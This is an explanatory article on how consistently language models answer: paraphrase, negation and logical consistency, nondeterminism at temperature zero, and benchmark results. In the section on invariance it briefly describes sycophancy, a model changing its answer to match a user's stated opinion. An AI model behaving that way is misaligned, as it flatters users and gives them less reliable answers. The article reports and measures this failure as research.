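# Self-consistency of language model outputs and its relation to robustness

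## What does it mean for a model's outputs to be consistent?

A language model is self-consistent when its outputs agree with each other in the way the relation between the inputs requires. For example, it should give the same answer to two questions with the same meaning, and opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial. A consistent model can still be wrong, since it can repeat the same mistake every time. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistency in Language Models* that users who rely on inconsistent models for medical, legal or financial decisions may receive conflicting information. They reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some authors devised a definition to suit their own experiments, others used a very broad one, and some gave none.

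### Why two answers can disagree

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, produces the same text whenever the context and the probabilities are the same, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, which means they pick each token at random in proportion to its probability.

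A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The network computes a score for each possible token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values shift probability towards the tokens that were already likely. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. The chance that two separate draws produce the same word is the sum of the squares of the four probabilities, which is about 33% at a temperature of 1, 46% at 0.5 and 91% at 0.1. Users cannot always lower the temperature. According to AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*, Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for that model, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

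Two outputs can use different words and still give the same answer, because the same fact can be stated in many ways. But a model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an early difference in wording can change what the rest of the answer says.

Chance is only part of the explanation, because even without it a model computes its answer to each prompt separately. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's programming interface as stateless, so a developer has to resend the whole conversation with every request (an optional feature, still in beta, stores it for a short time). Some products do carry information across conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT draws on a user's earlier chats for context in new ones. This added context may make agreement more likely, but it does not add a step that compares the new answer with old ones and rejects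 a mismatch.

### One fact, five tests

The Danube flows into the Black Sea. Several tests can show whether a model handles this fact consistently, and each measures something different.

Asking a model "Which sea does the Danube flow into?" twice, in identical words, tests its run-to-run consistency. Novikova and colleagues caution that a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it forces the model to use tokens it would normally avoid.

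The next test rewords the question as "Where does the Danube reach the sea?" Agreement between the two answers is paraphrase consistency. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) defined consistency solely in this sense, as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. They assembled 328 paraphrases of fill-in-the-blank queries, covering 38 kinds of factual relation, and found poor consistency in every model they tried. Newer systems have long since replaced those models.

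A model is logically consistent when its answers to related questions can all be true together. One way to test this is to negate a statement. A model that judges "the Danube flows into the Black Sea" to be true should judge "the Danube does not flow into the Black Sea" to be false. Novikova and colleagues also list symmetry, where swapping two inputs should leave the prediction unchanged, and transitivity. For example, transitivity requires a model that accepts that the Inn flows into the Danube, and that the Danube's water ends up in the Black Sea, to accept that the Inn's water ends up there too.

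A model may also mention the fact in passing. Suppose it writes a long essay on European rivers, stating in the second paragraph that the Danube flows into the Black Sea and in the ninth that it flows into the Adriatic. The essay is then internally inconsistent. Unlike in the other cases, the model had its earlier statement in the context when it wrote the later one.

Finally, we can ask a model whether its own answer is correct. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, introduced the term "generator-validator consistency" for agreement between the answer and the later judgment. In their example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" and then "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Measuring consistency by the share of answers a model approves would give a perfect score to a model that approves everything.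 Li and colleagues therefore asked at random for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer. The model passes only if it later approves what it offered as correct and rejects what it offered as incorrect, so a model that approves everything scores about 50%.

Questions with several right answers complicate the comparison further. A model asked to name a river that flows into the Black Sea might split its probability among the Danube, the Dnieper and the Dniester. A low probability for the Dniester then doesn't indicate doubt, because the probabilities of all the answers must sum to 1. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a model as consistent with its beliefs if, as a checker, it accepts exactly the answers it believes valid and, as an answerer, it gives some probability to each of these and none to anything else. The probabilities it assigns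 in the two roles do not have to match.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

Researchers use the word "self-consistency" in two ways. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) use it to mean the absence of contradictions, for example when a model compares points on a line or works out family relationships. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) use it to mean agreement among repeated samples from one prompt. They follow Wang and colleagues (2023), whose self-consistency method samples several answers to a question and returns the most frequent one.

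A model can give the same answer every time it is sampled and still contradict itself across questions. Asked which sea the Danube flows into, it might answer "the Black Sea" ten times out of ten, and also say ten times out of ten that the Danube does not flow into the Black Sea. "Majority voting" is a clearer name for the sampling method, and it leaves "self-consistency" for its ordinary sense, the consistency of a model with itself.

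### A general definition

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gave these cases a common form. Let R be a relation between inputs, such as "these two questions mean the same", and S a relation between outputs, such as "these two answers are equivalent". Consistency requires that whenever R holds between the inputs, S holds between the outputs. The score is

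φ = 1[R → S] − 1

where the bracket equals 1 if the implication is true and 0 if it is false. So φ is 0 when the model meets the requirement and −1 when it does not. If R fails, the implication is true automatically and the score is 0, which is as it should be: a question about the Danube and an unrelated one about the Nile place no demands on each other.

Because outputs vary from run to run, the relevant measure is the average of φ over many samples. Suppose a model answers "the Black Sea" with probability 0.9 and "the Adriatic" with probability 0.1, whichever of two wordings it receives. Two separate answers then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the average score is −0.18. Wu and colleagues instead put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of a question, sample 30 answers with it and 30 without, and compare the two distributions. Their score is 1 minus the distance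 between the distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the neutral sentence left the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, the model would score 1, apart from sampling error, even though 18% of its answer pairs conflict. The same behaviour can therefore receive very different scores in different papers.

Most requirements fall under one of two headings. The simpler is invariance, where the input changes in a way that should not matter and the output should stay the same. If g is the change and f the model, then f(g(x)) = f(x). Such changes include rewording the input, adding an irrelevant sentence, and adding the user's own opinion, as in "I think it's the Adriatic". A model that changes its answer to match that opinion shows sycophancy, a shift towards what the user seems to believe or want, which Pres and colleagues treat as a failure of invariance. The equals sign should be read loosely. *Coherence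 Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) interprets it as equivalence for the task at hand, so "the Black Sea" and "It empties into the Black Sea" can count as the same output.

Equivariance requires that when a change to the input should affect the output, the output changes to match: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g is the change to the input and g′ is the corresponding change to the output. For example, if g inserts a "not" into a true-or-false question, g′ swaps "true" and "false". Invariance and equivariance can each catch some failures that the other misses. A model that answered "true" to every question would satisfy any invariance but fail this equivariance test.

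Pres and colleagues extend equivariance to new knowledge: when a model learns a fact, its answers about everything that depends on the fact should change too. Their rule for this is slightly too strong, because it requires contradictory statements to receive contradictory verdicts. That is right for a statement and its negation. But "the Danube flows into the Adriatic" and "the Danube flows into the Caspian" contradict each other and are both false, so a model that correctly rejected both would score −1. For such pairs, S should forbid only accepting both. The general form still works with this correction, but the example shows how much depends on choosing R and S well.

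When a model checks an earlier answer, one output is a judgement about another, so the case does not fit neatly under either heading. Pres and colleagues treat such cases as a separate class, which they call meta-level consistency.

### Why ordinary training does not require agreement

Developers usually train a model by scoring each input-output pair separately. In supervised training, they raise the probability of a target output for each input. In reinforcement learning, a reward function grades the output the model produces. Pres and colleagues observe that both objectives are sums in which each term concerns a single input-output pair, so no term compares two answers.

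A reward based only on correct answers does not measure consistency. For example, two models might each be asked, in two wordings, which sea the Danube flows into (the Black Sea) and which sea the Volga flows into (the Caspian). Model A answers "the Black Sea" to all four questions. Model B answers one wording correctly and the other incorrectly for each river. With one point per correct answer, both models earn two points out of four, even though A is consistent across the paraphrases and B contradicts itself on both rivers.

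Consistency can still emerge as a by-product, because a model that learned the right answer to every question would also be consistent. Pres and colleagues accept that training on single pairs may produce consistency at scale, if the data are regular and broad enough and the model is expressive enough. They doubt there will be enough such data, so they propose adding consistency to the training objective. A survey of logical reasoning, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), likewise concludes that training on large sets of questions and answers is not enough by itself.

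### Consistency and accuracy

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which sea the Danube flows into. Stability and correctness can combine in four ways:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "Black Sea" ten times | "Black Sea" seven times, "Adriatic" three times |
| **Wrong** | "Adriatic" ten times | "Adriatic" five times, "Caspian" three times, "Black Sea" twice |

"Right" and "wrong" here describe a model's most frequent answer. If the model outputs the wrong answer "Adriatic" all ten times, repeating the question will not expose the error, and majority voting will return it.

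Accuracy limits inconsistency, at least when a question has only one right answer. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of two wordings, its two answers can differ on at most 20% of questions, because at least one answer must be wrong whenever they differ. By the same reasoning, a model whose answers differ on 20% of questions must get at least 10% of its answers wrong. Perfect consistency, however, is compatible with any error rate. Robustness is stricter than consistency in this respect, because it requires behaviour to remain correct or acceptable when the input changes.

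The link between disagreement and error is useful where nobody can look up the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out an earlier version of the rule that Pres and colleagues use. Their version also requires that the relation between the outputs be one that the true answers must satisfy. In their example, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where programmers run a program on related inputs and check that the results stand in the right relation, without having to know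 what any single result should be.

### When answers should differ

Differences between outputs are sometimes desirable. Someone who asks for ten opening lines for a story about the Danube wants ten different lines, and Novikova and colleagues count this kind of variety among the benefits of lower consistency. Under the general definition, the two requests are identical, but S does not require identical outputs. It might require only that each line suit the request.

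Consistency is harder to judge when a question is ambiguous. "Where does the Danube begin?" has two defensible answers, because some people count from the source of the Breg, its longer headstream, and others from Donaueschingen, where the Breg and the Brigach meet. A model that alternates between them has not necessarily made an error, but a reply that explained the ambiguity would be more useful and easier to keep consistent.

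New information can require a different answer. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks what to buy to control flash exposure in underwater photography. ChatGPT returns a general checklist when it has no memory of earlier chats, but recommends a particular trigger for the user's camera and housing when it does. The question is worded the same way both times, but the full input differs, so a test that compared only the questions would wrongly record an inconsistency.

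Pres and colleagues want to target specific failures rather than make models perfectly consistent, which requires deciding case by case which changes to an input should matter. The decision is easy for a typing error. It is harder for a user's remark such as "I think it's the Adriatic", which is normally no reason to change an answer about which sea the Danube flows into. A similar remark from a hydrologist about a little-known stream might be good evidence.

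## How often does the same question get a different answer?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. The text varies from run to run even at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding and should prevent this.

### Why identical prompts produce different text

The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The same thing happens on real hardware, usually on a smaller scale, and a large model performs billions of additions for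 every token.

Rounding would not make results vary between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. It points out that a GPU can repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time.

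They traced the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the fastest way to divide a sum among the cores depends on the number of requests. With many requests, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into parts and combines them at the end. The calculation for one user's prompt therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally likely.

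Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so fewer than 8% of pairs of texts were identical. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the GPU programs whose order of addition depended on batch size with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

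Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted different texts, which is a poor measure of how often two runs contradict each other.

The fix slows the server. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on the same work. People who use a model through a company's service depend on the company to apply the fix.

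### Repeated questions at higher temperatures and on different days

Above a temperature of zero, random sampling adds much more variation. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) asked nine open-weight models the same questions five times each at a temperature of 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question, Llama-3.1 405B gave the same answer all five times on 73.4% of questions, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B did so on 37.9%. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, all the runs agreed on 85% of the easiest problems but only 29.6% of the hardest.

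Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, also asked models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Small models typically answered 50–85% of the questions consistently, and medium-sized models seemed to do much better.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is closer to ordinary use than these controlled tests. Staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They allowed changes in phrasing if the answer stayed materially the same. They found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

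This suggests that plain contradictions are uncommon on questions of this kind. But over a test that runs for weeks, answers can change for reasons other than run-to-run inconsistency. A company may update its model, or a chatbot that searches the web may find new pages. The right answer may also change, in which case a chatbot that kept its old answer would be wrong. Full Fact also criticised chatbots for presenting outdated information as current.

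### Early tests of rewording

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, an early test of paraphrase consistency made up of reworded fill-in-the-blank sentences. It suited models that predict a missing word. Current models write whole replies, so a tester also has to decide whether two replies give the same answer.

Sclar and colleagues (2023) kept the words of prompts the same and changed only their format, such as the separators and spacing between parts. Accuracy moved by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). That was an extreme case, but later models remained sensitive. *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that small format changes still altered GPT-4o's predictions. In *RCScore*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) rewrote benchmark problems in several styles of instruction for ten models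 and saw accuracy shift by up to 16.7 points.

Anyone who compares two scores will notice a shift of that size. Changes in individual answers are harder to notice when the average stays the same.

### Three ways to score the same answers

The table below gives an invented example in which a model answers five questions, each worded four ways. Each question asks which sea a river flows into, and wrong answers are in bold.

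| River | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | Black Sea | Black Sea | Black Sea | Black Sea | 6 of 6 |
| Rhône | Mediterranean | **Atlantic** | Mediterranean | Mediterranean | 3 of 6 |
| Volga | Caspian | Caspian | **Black Sea** | **Black Sea** | 2 of 6 |
| Vistula | **North Sea** | Baltic | Baltic | Baltic | 3 of 6 |
| Elbe | **Baltic** | **Baltic** | **Baltic** | **Baltic** | 6 of 6 |
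| Correct | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | |

The model's accuracy is 60% with every wording. But between wordings 1 and 2, its answer on the Rhône goes from right to wrong, and its answer on the Vistula goes from wrong to right. These changes cancel out, so the average doesn't show that two of the five answers changed.

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. If a question has n wordings and n_a of them receive answer a, the share is

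Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over the different answers. For the Volga, this is (2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (4 × 3), or one third. Averaged over the five rivers, pairwise agreement is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Nalbandyan and colleagues use this measure under the name "consistency rate". It takes no account of correctness, so the Elbe scores as highly as the Danube.

Accuracy on any wording is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording, here four out of five, or 80%. Accuracy on every wording is the share that it answers correctly in all four, here one out of five, or 20%. Faghih and colleagues interpret the higher figure as an estimate of a model's knowledge and the lower one as what it can reliably answer.

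Both figures depend on how many wordings the tester tries. With only wordings 1 and 2, accuracy on every wording would be 40%, because the Volga would count as well as the Danube. As wordings are added, this figure can only fall or stay the same, while accuracy on any wording can only rise or stay the same. Results from tests with different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable.

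Another choice is whether to compare the answers themselves or only whether each one is correct. Suppose a model is asked four times which sea the Volga flows into, and it correctly answers the Caspian Sea twice, then the Black Sea once and the Aral Sea once. Only one pair of answers matches, but two pairs match if both wrong answers are simply marked "incorrect". Faghih and colleagues calculated both measures for mathematics problems. When Llama 3 8B answered two randomly drawn wordings of a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the answers differed 45% of the time, but one was correct and the other incorrect only 11% of the time.

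### How often rewording changes the answer

The largest of the recent tests, reported in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), covered 34 models and nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the four options stayed in the same order. On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the original and its paraphrases on about 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. It chose three different options on roughly 2–5% of questions and all four on less than 1%.

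These averages probably overstate how consistent the models are. Six of the 34 models scored between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, about what guessing would achieve, and their scores were almost identical. They would get such scores if each picked the same option number every time, which would also make them perfectly consistent.

Faghih and colleagues tested free-form answers instead. They gave 13 models about eight paraphrases, on average, of each question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tested the models on three other benchmarks. Average accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of the score on the original wording, but many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

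A model's accuracy can stay the same even when the verdicts on many individual questions change. Qwen3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, correctly answered 16.9% of 385 questions in their original wording from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It scored 16.9% again when the researchers took the most frequent verdict across paraphrases of each question, but the verdict changed on 23% of the questions. The published rates imply that 22 questions went from right to not right, 22 went the other way, and about 45 moved between a wrong answer and no attempt at an answer.

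Larger models changed less, but they still lost a good deal when they had to be right in every wording. These are results from the same benchmark:

| TruthfulQA, % correct | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
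| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 59% correctly in every wording. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it answered 38% correctly in the original wording, 49% in at least one wording and 25% in every wording.

Nalbandyan and colleagues kept each question the same and reworded the instructions around it. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1 70B was asked who is on the $500 bill. It correctly chose William McKinley after one set of instructions but chose Benjamin Franklin after another. Across the prompts they tried, no model exceeded 69.8% pairwise agreement on the mathematics benchmark. Wording explains only part of this disagreement, because some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others did not. One prompt, which told the model to reply with only a single letter,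 lowered every model's accuracy so sharply on the two multiple-choice benchmarks that the researchers excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

Changing the order of the answer options can affect comparisons between models. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B beat the 70B version by 1 point with one order (70.5% against 69.5%) and by 12 points with another (75% against 63%).

Rankings of many models are more stable. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings on original and reworded questions using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. τ was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Most models scored lower on the reworded questions, though. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, 28 models scored lower, one scored higher and five stayed about the same.

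One possible reason is that the models had seen the original questions during training. Lunardi and colleagues lean towards this explanation because the loss tended to be more common on older benchmarks, although the trend was not statistically significant. Memorisation would explain why a model fails on a paraphrase after getting the original right, but not the opposite change. Faghih and colleagues also found that change often, as with the 22 questions that Qwen3 1.7B gained.

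Lunardi, Faghih and their colleagues always took the most likely token so that random sampling would not affect the results, but the Feynman experiment shows that answers can still vary somewhat between runs. Repeating the original wording as often as the paraphrases would show how much of the disagreement comes from the rewording. None of the models tested dates from 2026, so these percentages are not estimates for the best current systems.

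### Asking the model to reword the question

A model that can answer some wordings of a question but not others might do better when given several at once. Faghih and colleagues tried this with self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several versions of the question, then answers once with them as context. The method requires no further training, whereas *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tunes models on paraphrases.

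On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers with self-paraphrasing. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the method can partly recover knowledge that the original wording did not elicit. But these six models also gave more wrong answers, because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so its gain looks more like extra guessing than recovered knowledge.

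The GPT-4.1 results support the method better. Its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its wrong answers barely changed. GPT-4o instead attempted fewer questions and gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers. *Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering* cites some further support for using several wordings together, from work by Lauriola and colleagues (2025) in which evaluating multiple paraphrases jointly improved accuracy.

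### What changes besides the answer

Rewording a question can affect whether a model answers it at all. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o did not attempt 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases. For Qwen3 14B, the share rose from 24.8% to 35.0%. The share of correct answers fell by only 1 to 3 points for these models, so measuring correct answers alone would miss the larger rise in unattempted questions.

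The format can change too. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) rewrote the content of requests and found that models often no longer replied in the format the original task required, even at temperature zero. Their evaluation covered 150 queries. This matters most when another program reads the output. Software that expects "Yes" or "No" may fail on a paragraph of explanation, and an automatic grader may miss a correct answer and mark it wrong.

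A model's answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on how the wording invites agreement. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of rewording: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with an antonym, adding a phrase that seeks agreement, and strengthening that phrase. Many models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question sought agreement, as in "The Danube is longer than the Rhine, isn't it?"

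Models had particular trouble with antonyms. Changing "longer" to "shorter" in a question comparing two rivers should turn a "Yes" into a "No", so this tests equivariance. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and later training did not fully remove them.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in English, German and Polish in which models leaned towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can favour "no" overall and still move towards "yes" when someone adds "isn't it?" to the question.

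Opinion questions have no correct answer, so stability is one of the few things a tester can measure. Stability matters to researchers who use models in place of human survey respondents. *Evaluating Response Reliability Under Varying Likert-Scale Formulations in Survey-Style MCQA* applies to such models the survey research standard that the same respondent should give stable answers to equivalent forms of a question.

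Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average of about 90% of answers or slightly more matched the majority answer to the question. Pairwise agreement would be lower. If one answer in five differs from the rest, 80% match the majority but only 60% of pairs agree.

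A high score can also come from a habit of giving the same reply to everything. To allow for this, Alhetelah and Ahmad used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement between answers to the original and reworded questions, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model says "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Two of its answers to unrelated questions would agree 82% of the time by chance alone. An observed agreement of 88% then gives a κ of only 0.33. The actual values were 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.64 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 0.31 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The last two models owed more of their apparent stability to chance agreement.

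Wording also affects alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. TruthfulQA is broadly one of these tests, because it measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer who reported only GPT-4.1's 76% on the original wordings would overstate how reliably the model avoids those falsehoods.

Tests for harmful behaviour may need to find failures that occur only on rare wordings. If a model misbehaves on 5% of the ways to word a request, a test with one randomly chosen wording has a 5% chance of revealing the problem. With 20 wordings drawn independently, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

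### Do the paraphrases mean the same thing?

Most of this evidence relies on paraphrases that another language model wrote. A paraphrase can drop a condition or shift the emphasis of the question, and a different answer may then be correct.

Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since these would test very little. GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the paraphrases, then judged whether each one asked for the same information as the original. A separate model checked whether the original and the paraphrase logically implied each other. Five people also reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements matched the automatic ones in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

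Even a small share of faulty paraphrases matters when measuring accuracy on every wording, because one faulty paraphrase can make the whole set count as wrong. On GSM8K, human agreement was 92.4% and each question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases had all changed the meaning and were spread at random, about half of the questions would have had at least one faulty version (1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49). The TruthfulQA results are safer because human agreement was 98.0%.

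On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues counted how often the verdict on the original question differed from the majority verdict on its paraphrases. When they kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, the rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of the inconsistency in the two stronger models, but very little of it in the weaker one.

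Lunardi and colleagues relied on indirect evidence that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. The number of different answers grew steadily as they added paraphrases, in any order, and average accuracy was 54% on both the first paraphrase and the fifth. This shows that no paraphrase was much worse than the others, but all five could still have changed the meaning sometimes, and the researchers call for manual checks.

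Another approach is to restrict the kinds of rewording from the start. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with controlled changes to vocabulary and syntax, designed so that the original and reworded versions would be true under the same conditions.

Opinion questions are the hardest to paraphrase without changing their meaning. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's study, one author reviewed all 1,000 paraphrases and corrected about 7% of them. Their sample set still includes one question about whether higher education should be free for students and another about whether governments should eliminate university tuition fees. Someone who wants universities to pay for free places from their own endowments could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second.

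## Do a model's answers fit together logically?

Tests of logical consistency use sets of questions whose answers constrain each other. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Test | If a model accepts that... | ...it should also |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | the Rhine flows through Cologne | reject "the Rhine does not flow through Cologne" |
| Entailment | Cologne is in Germany | accept that Cologne is in Europe |
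| Symmetry | Germany borders Poland | accept that Poland borders Germany |
| Transitivity | the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and the Elbe is longer than the Thames | accept that the Rhine is longer than the Thames |
| Composition | the Rhine reaches the sea in the Netherlands, whose capital is Amsterdam | answer "Amsterdam" when asked for the capital of the country where the Rhine reaches the sea |

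Entailment works in only one direction, since a city can be in Europe without being in Germany. Transitivity links facts that use the same relation, while composition can combine different relations in a two-step question.

### Negation

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 base questions and four reformulations of each. One base question gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet. It adds that it is raining and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which means the same. Another asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". A third asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the correct answer from "Yes" to "No".

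GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning turned off, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. This stricter score counts any error as a failure, even one that contradicts no other answer, but nearly all the failures here involved a contradiction. The percentages imply that 139 sets of questions failed and that the model got only four base questions wrong, so at least 135 sets contained a correct answer and another that conflicted with it. Rewriting the question as its contrapositive led to the most errors, while putting it in the passive voice led to very few.

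Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without it. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. On those questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 as wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, had the best overall score, 96.9%.

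Open questions that contain "not" are harder for models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37–71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

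The models repeated an answer they had been asked to avoid more often when they had been more confident in it, although knowing the right answer should make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the way the network handles "not". When the open-weight models they examined are asked for something that is not the capital of Spain, some components weaken the recall of "Madrid" while others promote a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the weakening is too slight, the model still answers "Madrid". People seldom ask such questions, so these rates probably overstate how often negation causes errors in ordinary use.

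### Entailment and symmetry

Testers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns instead of the answers it states. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, did this for models that had been through pretraining only. They took the probability of the last word in sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog" and "A Golden Retriever is a mammal", and rescaled it to estimate how acceptable the model finds each sentence. If these estimates are p for "dog" and q for "mammal", the probability that the entailment holds is

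1 − p(1 − q)

since it fails only when the first sentence is acceptable and the second is not. With p and q both at 0.5, this gives 0.75, and a model passes if it does better.

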